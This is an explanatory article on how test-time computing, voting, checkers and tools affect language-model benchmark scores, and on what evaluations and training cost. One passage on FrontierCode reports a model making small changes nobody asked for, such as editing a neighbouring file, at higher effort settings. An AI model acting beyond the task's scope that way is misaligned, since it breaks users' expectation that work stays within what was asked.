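A language model does roughly the same amount of computing for each token it writes. It therefore does very little computing on a problem if it replies with a single letter, and more if it writes out its working, where each new token can build on the results already written. In the electron question, the model can work one step at a time, writing that half of 60 degrees is 30, then that the cosine of 30 degrees is about 0.87, and then squaring that to get 0.75.

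Longer reasoning also gives the model a chance to catch its mistakes. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 98% of the time. Its chance of getting through without a mistake is:

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 98% of the time. Its chance of getting every step right is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. If the model uses more computing to reread its work and fixes half of its mistakes, it gets each step right 99% of the time, and the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

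Models need training to use longer reasoning well. Epoch AI attributes the large improvement from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA Diamond to this "reasoning training" rather than to a large increase in training compute.

Longer reasoning can partly make up for a weaker model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gives an example in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. A larger model reached a certain GPQA Diamond score with 111,300 tokens. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match it, about 14 times as many. But longer reasoning eventually stops raising scores. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that scores levelled off early on school-level mathematics and much later on GPQA and AIME. Extra computing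 didn't help with problems beyond a model's ability.

### Many answers and a vote

A tester can also ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of five independent tries is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, a majority vote over five independent tries is right about 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote is right only about 32% of the time, because voting favours whichever answer the model already tends to give.

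When a question has four options, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes because the wrong votes may be split among the other three. If a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time, taking the most common of five answers raises its accuracy to about 51%, with ties broken at random.

Voting can't fix a mistake that the model makes in most of its attempts. Suppose a model fails to halve the angle in 70% of its attempts at the electron question and answers 1/4, but gives the correct answer, 3/4, in the rest. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, a vote of five is right 16% of the time, and a vote of 101 is almost never right.

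Choosing the most common of five answers to each question would raise Astra's GPQA score to more than 99.9% if Astra were equally likely to miss every question, but would not change the score if Astra always misses the same ones.

### Many answers and a checker

The chance that at least one of k independent answers is right is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance of getting at least one right answer rises quickly with more tries, even for a weak model. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each try, there is a 65% chance that ten tries include a right answer, and a 99.5% chance that fifty do. But someone who guesses at random ten times on a four-option question will also include the right letter 94% of the time. The chance of including a right answer is therefore a usable score only if there is a way to pick that answer out.

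For some tasks, software can do this. It can run a program to see whether it works, or check a proof written in Lean. A GPQA question has no such test, so a second model would have to judge the answers. Suppose this checker rejects a share a of the right answers and accepts a share b of the wrong ones, and the system keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The accepted answer is then right with probability:

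p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b)

If 10% of a system's answers are right, and the checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, only 50% of the answers it accepts will be right, however many the system tries. There are nine wrong answers for every right one, so the checker accepts as many wrong answers as right ones. If it accepted only 1% of wrong answers, 91% of the answers it accepted would be right.

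*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can organise scattered information, shows that running a model several times can add little to its score without a reliable way to pick out the best answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra attempted each task three times. Using the reference answers to pick the best run raised the average score by 4.5 points. Without the reference answers, a majority vote raised it by 0.5 points and a consensus method lowered it by 0.2, though both used three times as many tokens as a single run.

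### Tools and teams of agents

Tools let a model look things up or hand over work it does badly. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, web search and code execution raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) from 60.9% to 65.0%. Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss HLE and marked answers wrong if it confirmed that the model had found them on such pages. On a test of reading specialised charts, tools for cropping images and running code raised the score from 42.6% to 86.2%. On a test of reasoning about long professional documents, tools made no difference.

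Anthropic also tried teams of agents on ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Five copies of Fable 5.1 working together reached a score of 0.6 in half the time one copy took, but used more tokens. The highest final score came from a different arrangement, in which a lead agent created helpers and gave them instructions.

### o3 and the ARC puzzles

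The best-documented early case of heavy test-time computing is the December 2024 test of o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-1 is a puzzle test rather than a graduate exam. The solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, reports two runs on 100 puzzles that it keeps mostly private.

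| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The larger o3-preview run used about 172 times as much computing and scored 12 points higher, a gain of about 1.6 points for each doubling. Samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the extra computing went into more samples, not longer ones. ARC Prize could only guess how o3-preview worked. It first suggested that a second model guided the search for a solution. Later, in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, it gave o3-preview as an example of sampling many times and then voting or looking for a consensus.

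The cost estimates for these runs have changed by a factor of up to ten, although the token counts stayed the same. OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3-preview, so ARC Prize used the prices of other models. It first estimated that the larger run cost about $3,000 per puzzle. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive older model, and Tom's Guide reported the new estimate in *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which lowered the estimate for the larger run to $4,560 per puzzle. The estimate for the smaller run fell from $200 to $26. By comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

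The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize did not count the result because it tended to finish the easier puzzles first. In a later test at high effort, it scored 60.8% at $0.50 per puzzle.

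Less computing is only one possible reason for the lower scores. ARC Prize lists five differences between the two versions:

- The released o3 was a different model.
- It could handle images, while o3-preview worked only with text.
- It had less computing available for each answer.
- OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, but hadn't trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles.
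- OpenAI had adjusted the released model for chat and other products.

The two o3-preview runs are therefore much better evidence of what computing adds than a comparison between o3-preview and the released o3.

### Where scores level off

Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's Astra at all five effort settings on its Intelligence Index.

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens (millions) | Minutes per task |
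|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

Raising the effort setting from low to medium added nine points and used about 8 million more tokens, while going from high to max added two points and used about 29 million more. On the September version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost per task at $0.82 at low effort and $3.26 at max. Claude Fable 5.1 has an even wider range. According to Artificial Analysis, it used 11 times as many tokens at max as at low, and its score rose from 58 to 66 on an earlier version of the index.

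On GPQA Diamond, Astra's score had levelled off by xhigh effort, which is unsurprising so close to the accuracy ceiling. But scores can also level off far below the ceiling. On the original version of CritPt, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* reports scores for Claude Fable 5.2 of 32.9% at high effort, 35.7% at xhigh and 35.4% at max.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested much larger token budgets at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and counted every token the models read or wrote.

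| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HLE, no model levelled off within the usual budget. Without feedback on their answers, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving at the end. The FrontierMath figure is much less certain because it comes from only 12 problems. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, shows that a small budget is sometimes enough.

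The HLE gain overstates what an ordinary user would get. Models could submit up to 999 answers to a question, and McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of them was right. In half of the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. The average gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. Even the 8.3-point gain depends on using the answer key to find the right submission. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most of the tests.

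A higher effort setting doesn't always use more computing in total. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at max. The run cost $38,166 at low effort but only $26,098 at max, perhaps because better planning meant fewer wasted moves. In a second harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, for less money, so keeping the earlier reasoning helped more than raising the effort did.

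### When more reasoning doesn't help

Long reasoning seems to help less with looking things up than with mathematics. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* tested models on more than 150 web-research tasks. GPT-5 scored 49.6% at low effort and 48.1% at high, while its cost per task rose from $0.25 to $0.39. Gemini 3 Flash also lost two points, Claude Opus 4.5 stayed level, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained two. Differences of two points on about 150 tasks could easily be chance, so the results are weak support for FutureSearch's conclusion that extra effort can make results worse. They are better evidence that it improved accuracy very little.

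The evidence that longer reasoning can lower accuracy is stronger for questions with distracting details. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many fruits they had if they had an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the researchers asked it to think for longer. It sometimes considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers. The researchers designed these questions to cause errors, and they found no such drop on standard arithmetic tests.

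Sometimes a score falls with more computing because of how the test awards points. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Claude Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. With more effort, it passed more correctness checks but also made small changes nobody had asked for, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file. The test counts any change outside the task as a failure.

Longer reasoning can also stop improving accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two fairly small downloadable models between 500 and 16,000 tokens per AIME problem. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell, but with only 60 problems, a small drop is weak evidence.

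### Whether a high-budget score is fair

OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives the model's highest score at any effort setting. At medium effort, the default, Astra scores 52 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 57 at its best setting. Choosing the highest of five scores also favors settings that did well by chance. If all five settings were equally good and each score varied by half a point by chance, the highest would be about 0.6 points too high on average.

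Critics think such scores overstate the ability of the product that people can use. ARC Prize argues that developers can "buy" accuracy with computing and should always report the cost. It calls accuracy scores reported without a cost "marketing, not science". Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, called the larger o3-preview run "preposterous" because the model wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly as many as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 would offer less computing than o3-preview had used.

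McFadyen and colleagues argue that small token budgets are misleading, since a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. They compare this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss progress. This matters most for safety tests, because a well-funded attacker could pay for far more computing than the tester did.

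An expensive score can also show which abilities will soon be cheap. In December 2024, ARC Prize advised people to plan for o3-preview's abilities to become competitive with human work fairly soon as costs fell. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that Astra, a model it sells to the public, scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 87.5% for the larger o3-preview run.

Not every high-budget score is a good forecast of what models will do once computing is cheaper. Lower prices could make it affordable to take 1,024 samples of every answer, or to let a model reason for ten times as long. But if a score depends on telling the model when it is right, a laboratory can't get the same benefit on a question whose answer nobody knows, unless it has some other way to check.

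The right budget also depends on how much a correct answer is worth. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, proposes an "expenditure-adjusted score". This is the score that a free model would need in order to be as useful as the real one at its best budget. If a user values each correct answer at a fixed sum, it works out as:

adjusted score = score − cost per question / value of a correct answer

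To choose a computing budget, a user can divide the cost per question by the value of a correct answer, subtract the result from the score, and pick the budget with the highest adjusted score. In FutureSearch's test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1% at low effort for $0.24 per question and 55.0% at high effort for $0.55. If a correct answer is worth $10, low effort is better, with an adjusted score of 50.7% against 49.5%. If it is worth $50, high effort is better, with 53.9% against 52.6%. The two settings break even when a correct answer is worth about $16.

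A report of a benchmark score should also state the effort setting, the tokens and money spent per question, the number of answers the model gave, and the method for choosing among them. Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond at xhigh effort, two settings above the default, with one answer to each question in each run.

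## Working out what a score costs

Developers charge one rate for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes, so:

cost per question = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The output includes any reasoning the developer hides from the customer. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra. Suppose a GPQA question takes 300 tokens and Astra writes 10,000 in reply, about as many as Claude Opus 4.5 used in its thinking mode. The question costs 0.3 cents and the reply costs 50 cents. If only 500 of the output tokens are visible, someone who forgot the hidden reasoning would put the total at less than 3 cents.

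The cost of a whole test follows directly:

cost of a test = cost per question × number of questions × number of runs

Five passes through the 198 Diamond questions would cost about $498 on these assumptions.

### Rereading and grading

On GPQA, nearly all the cost is for output. Input makes up more of the cost for agents that use tools, because they reread what has happened so far at every step. In the long web search tests that *LongSearchEval* (2026) describes, models read 2.78 billion tokens and wrote 60.5 million, or 46 read for each one written.

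Many developers charge less for input that a model has recently processed and stored, called cached text. For Astra, OpenAI takes 90% off the input price when cached text is reread, and adds 25% when text is first stored. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record it has to reread. It reads 2.55 million tokens in all, which would cost $25.50 at the full price. With caching, storing the new text costs $1.25 and rereading the old text costs $2.45, for a total of $3.70. Two estimates of the same run, both made in good faith, could therefore differ by a factor of about seven if only one accounts for caching.

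Grading can also be a large part of the bill. Of LongSearchEval's $2,943 budget, $1,812 went to collecting the answers, $677 to preparing the grading criteria and checking sources, and $454 to two judging models and an arbiter. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which collects published test results, assumes that a grading model adds 60% to the tokens a test uses. GPQA avoids this expense because it needs no grading model.

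### The price of a fixed score

In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents an answer in January 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna achieved about the same score for $0.0004 an answer in mid-2026. Ten runs of the benchmark produce 1,980 answers, which cost $594 at the first price and about 79 cents at the second.

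The study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each one, the researchers found the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates over three years, using any model and settings. That price fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8% of the original (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall.

The price in the GPQA example fell much faster than that average. It fell 725-fold (Epoch's figure before rounding) in just under 18 months, or about 80-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) explain that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. One possible reason is that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until its competitors catch up. The price will probably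 not fall another 725-fold in the next 18 months.

The model Epoch started from was probably o3-mini, though Roodman and Bye call it o3 and date its release to January 31, 2025. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats the name. But OpenAI didn't release o3 to the public until April 2025, and the January date fits o3-mini, a smaller model that first appears in another researcher's price records in February 2025. If the 30-cent figure is for o3, the price fell by the same amount in about 15 months instead of 18.

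The study measures what customers pay, which may differ from what the computing costs the company. Nils H. Lehr, commenting on Epoch's summary, pointed out that investors let AI companies run at a loss, so subsidies could account for part of the fall in prices. He expected the curve to be much flatter if those losses were included. Roodman and Bye say their numbers are reasonably representative but not exact.

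### The price of the best score

*The Price of Progress*, first published in November 2025, covers the same trend and an opposite one. In the revised version, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest price on archived Artificial Analysis pages. They then estimated how the cost of running a test changed between April 2024 and November 2025, after adjusting for the score.

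| Test | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

These figures cover only models that offered the best score for their price when they came out. The SWE-bench range includes a rise in price because it is based on only 13 data points. The falls are smaller than Epoch's, but the ranges are wide and the periods differ, so the two sets of results don't clearly conflict. Both show much larger falls than the 7% a year found by tracking the prices of individual models.

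Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the price declines. Anyone can run a downloadable model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA. Hardware for the same work gets about 30% cheaper each year, and they attribute the remaining fall, roughly threefold a year, to better algorithms.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even while prices fall. If the price of computing falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the record score costs ten times as much as before. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

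Cost affects how much progress the scores represent. When Gundlach and colleagues allowed for the cost of each run, the yearly improvement on GPQA among the best-value models fell by about half. Spending accounted for much less of the improvement on the other two tests. The analysis can't prove that spending caused the improvement, because newer and larger models tend to differ in many other ways. Allowing for cost also made no difference among the seven models that set GPQA records.

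### List prices for the same capability

Government statisticians often measure inflation by following the price of the same product from month to month. This works badly for AI because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, followed individual models this way from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that prices per token fell by only 7% a year.

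Zhu, who works at the Oxford Internet Institute, then estimated what had happened to the price of a given amount of capability. The data combine 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. In simplified form, the calculation is:

log of price = constant + g × capability + month effect

Here g is how much the price rises with capability, and the month effect is what remains after allowing for capability. If the month effects fall, the same capability is getting cheaper. The estimated price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole fall came from models getting better.

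Half of the fall happened in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared in the data. There was no fall from January to July 2026. The figure of 40% a year therefore reflects a few product launches and is a poor guide to next year.

Zhu's first version gave a faster fall, equivalent to 52% a year. It included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and much of that month's price movement came from the switch in source. The median price of the 203 models with prices in both July and August hadn't changed, so Zhu dropped August from the main result.

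Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis had counted those tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. The price per task may well have fallen, but Zhu couldn't tell from any of the results whether it had fallen or risen.

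The numbers from the three studies look contradictory mainly because they answer different questions. Consider three invented models:

| Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best | 75% | $10 | 10,000 | 10 cents |
| This year's cheap model | 75% | $2 | 5,000 | 1 cent |
| This year's best | 90% | $10 | 50,000 | 50 cents |

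A buyer who needs a score of only 75% pays a tenth of last year's price, the kind of fall Epoch measured, while one who always wants the best model pays five times as much as last year, the rise Gundlach and colleagues found. The price per token for last year's best performance fell to a fifth. Zhu's main index averages changes of this kind over the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose.

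Even the lowest price per token among fairly capable models fell more slowly in Zhu's analysis than in Epoch's, by 57% a year, or 2.3-fold, compared with 13-fold. Part of the difference could come from newer models needing fewer tokens for the same score. Zhu has figures for tokens per task for only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices, which is too few to tell.

### An audit of the capability scale

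Zhu's index depends on one accurate capability number for each model. No benchmark has been run on every model, so Zhu put all the scores on one scale using ten "anchor" benchmarks that had enough results from both older and newer models. GPQA Diamond set the scale's unit. Zhu then checked the scale with Kane's method, going through the four links from scoring to decision in order.

If models have trained on a benchmark's questions, they should do better on it than expected from their other scores. Zhu planned to check for this by comparing models released before and after each benchmark came out, but the comparison failed for seven of the ten anchors because there were too few earlier models. GPQA Diamond, for example, had seven results from models released before it and 248 from models released after.

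The backup test compared models by year of release and allowed for scores bunching near 100%. Of the nine anchors with enough data, six behaved differently for newer models: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande (a test of common sense) and ARC (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles).

This pattern is consistent with contamination, but the test can't rule out that other differences between models from different years caused it. For example, training in long reasoning could have raised scores on GPQA more than on a test of common sense, even without a leak.

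The four anchors that weren't flagged may not be clean either. Zhu's appendix shows that the original before-and-after test could examine three of them and flagged all three. The hardest level of the MATH problems is the only one of the ten anchors that neither test flagged.

Zhu could not determine whether the benchmarks measure one general capability or several, because too few models had been tested on the same benchmarks. Most pairs of anchor benchmarks ranked models similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.81. The weakly correlated pairs all involved GSM8K and the older knowledge tests, so school mathematics may be partly a separate ability.

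**The scale passed an easy extrapolation test.** Newer models had higher measured capability, and the scale agreed closely with Epoch's Capabilities Index and also matched how people rank models' answers. Zhu concedes that almost any competent measure would pass this test. The scale failed a stricter comparison that used answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The correlation was above 0.7 on three of them but only 0.1 on chess puzzles.

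The scale is most precise for the best models, because companies and testers run them on more benchmarks. Weaker models have fewer scores and therefore larger errors. Zhu had expected the scale to be least precise for the best models, because old benchmarks can no longer tell them apart.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six flagged anchors. The models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 means identical order, but the price index changed much more. The table shows the yearly fall in price under three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates.

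| Method | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 20 plausible values for each model (the method chosen in advance) | 40% | 29% |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average for models that appeared in the same month | 53% | 30% |
| Treat every estimate as exact | 59% | 32% |

The drop is too large to be chance under the second and third methods, but it could be chance under the first. Zhu doesn't know which method is right for these data. Without the six anchors, only the third method rules out that prices didn't fall.

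### Why a sound ranking can hide wrong distances

A change that barely moved the ranking could still cut the estimated price fall by nearly half, because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and a ranking shows only which is better.

Suppose that last year model P had a capability of 0 and cost $1, and model Q had a capability of 1 and cost $2, so each extra unit of capability doubled the price. This year, model R costs $2. If R's capability is 3, a model that good would have cost $8 on last year's pattern, so the price has fallen by 75%. If R's capability is 1.5, it would have cost $2.83, so the price has fallen by 29%. In both cases, R ranks highest in capability, followed by Q and then P.

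In Zhu's data, removing the six anchors hardly changed the average model's improvement. But it roughly halved the link between capability and price under the second and third methods, so the same improvement was worth much less.

The same problem affects the comparison between Astra and the human experts. Zhu's scale converts each score into the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones, which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the 15-point gap between the experts' 81.3% and Astra's 96.3% is more than twice as large as the gap between 66.3% and 81.3%. Rising just two more points, from 96.3% to 98.3%, would count for about as much as rising from 66.3% to 81.3%. A few errors in the answer key or a small leak could easily account for those two points. Such faults could make the size of Astra's lead almost meaningless, even if Astra is correctly ranked above the experts.

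### What evaluators can afford

Since June, Artificial Analysis (2026) has published a cost per task for each model, which is the total cost of running its Intelligence Index divided by the number of tasks. In the first list, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task and scored 44, while Claude Fable 5 cost $3.25 and scored 60. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task at its highest setting, compared with $3.26 for Astra, which had the same score.

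Based on Astra's token counts, the full index appears to have around 2,000 tasks. One run would then cost roughly $6,500 for Astra and $15,000 for Fable 5.1. These are rough estimates because the counts come from slightly different versions of the index. A company that sells benchmark data can afford that for every major release, but most university groups can't.

Smaller projects are still possible. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a test of what models know, evaluated 20 models in the autumn for about $705, including test runs and web searches. Running the grading model on the researchers' own computers saved money.

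The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of test. In *PerfArena* (2026), which measures how fast models' programs run, one set of problems cost $0.56 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $19.56 with Claude Fable 5.1. Generating programs for the whole project cost only $162. The project took about 15 days, mostly for checking and timing the programs, so a small team running a similar test may be limited more by time than by money.

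Tests in which a model operates a computer are harder to repeat. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) ran each model once, as an earlier test, OSWorld, had done. It says OSWorld used single runs because each cost up to thousands of dollars per model, and because results should vary little between runs with more than 300 tasks. The average score may vary little, but a single run can't show which tasks a model completes reliably.

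Using fewer questions also saves money. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each of their five main benchmarks and gave each model five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. On Humanity's Last Exam, with up to 5 million tokens per attempt, one model could use up to 2.5 billion tokens under one set of conditions. If Astra used them all, the bill would be at least $2,500, even if nearly every token were cheap cached text. Running all 2,500 questions would cost 25 times as much. But using fewer questions makes the score less precise. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 5 points with 100 questions, compared with 1 point with 2,500.

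Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, and good questions are expensive to write. Each GPQA Diamond question cost about $600 to make, as much as roughly 1,200 answers from Astra at 50 cents each. Repeating old questions is therefore cheaper, though it reduces the margin of error less. The gap between the cost of writing questions and the cost of running them can be wider for tests of real work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of creating GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, at about $566,000. That figure assumes standard wages and is probably too low.

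Nobody is likely to repeat more than a small share of published results. *Every Eval Ever* contains about 230,000 of them, each for one model on one benchmark. It estimates that rerunning them all would take about 44 billion tokens, including grading, or around $740,000 at Astra's prices. The estimate assumes 1,000 questions per benchmark and only 20 output tokens per answer. A model that reasons before answering can easily write hundreds of times as many tokens, so the real cost would be far higher.

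Gundlach and colleagues argue that these costs have shifted independent testing from universities to private firms such as Artificial Analysis. The firms do useful work, but they keep some information, including historical prices, hidden or hard to get. Readers have to trust a few companies' results because hardly anyone else can afford to check them.

Checking Astra's GPQA score with five passes would cost about $500, so cost is a poor excuse for not doing it. Checking whether Astra can do a scientist's work would cost much more, because those tests involve long projects, many steps and often human graders.

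Waiting for prices to fall would make testing cheaper, but the results could come too late to be useful. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Cottier (2025) estimated that thorough testing of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Those abilities soon become cheap enough for many more people to use, including people who might misuse them. An evaluator who waited from January 2025 to mid-2026 could have tested for a 75% score on GPQA for under a dollar, but by then anyone could have bought the same performance for a fraction of a cent per question.

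## What training adds and what it costs

The cost per question covers only the computing that a customer buys. OpenAI first had to train Astra, and the price of each answer has to help pay for that training. Training also affects what a score can show, because a developer can train a model on questions much like the ones in the test.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model goes through trillions of tokens of text and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the real tokens become more probable. Developers measure progress by the loss:

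loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the real next token)

A model that always gives the actual next token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, which falls to 0.22 if the chance is 80%. The next line of a physics textbook is much easier to predict if the model has learned some physics, so pretraining is where it would learn that the electron-spin rule uses half the angle.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. For problems with checkable answers, the model writes several solutions, a program compares each final answer with a key, and the software makes the solutions whose answers match more probable.

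Suppose a model solves the electron question in 30% of its attempts. A majority vote lowers that rate, as the earlier example showed, because the wrong answer is more common. Reinforcement learning can raise it, because the answer key identifies the attempts that worked. If each round of training doubled the odds of a correct solution, the success rate would rise from 30% to 46%, then 63%, then 77%.

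The method has nothing to reinforce if none of the model's attempts succeeds. On a four-option question, a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, so training can reward bad reasoning. It also rewards wrong answers when the answer key is wrong.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists some losses next to scores on a capability index called AECI.

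| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the GPT and o-series models after pretraining, yet it scored below o1 and o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses, and their index scores were 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss on its own code, so Claude losses can't be compared with GPT losses.

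Reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation for o1's lead, though some of the lead comes from the extra tokens o1 uses when it answers. Their effects are hard to separate because reinforcement learning also trains a model to use those tokens well.

### Estimating the training bill

A standard formula gives the computing for pretraining:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those.

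Take an invented model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. In an hour it does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the run takes 6.25 million chip-hours and costs $12.5 million. With 10,000 chips, the run would take 26 days.

Training is a fixed cost, so the amount it adds to each answer depends almost entirely on how much people use the model. If the model answers a billion questions, training adds 1.25 cents to each. If it answers only 10 million, training adds $1.25, more than twice the 50 cents that a long answer from Astra might cost.

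Answering takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A 10,000-token reply from the invented model therefore takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, and 4.5 billion such replies would use as much computing as pretraining.

The $12.5 million is far below the full cost of making a model. It leaves out:

- failed runs, and the smaller experiments that come before the main one
- researchers' and engineers' pay
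- buying, writing and cleaning the training data
- chips that sit idle or break down
- safety testing
- reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate the text it learns from. Suppose the invented model attempts a million problems 64 times each, at 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes six, for a total of about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is 6% of the pretraining compute, but ten times as many attempts would use more than half as much compute as pretraining.

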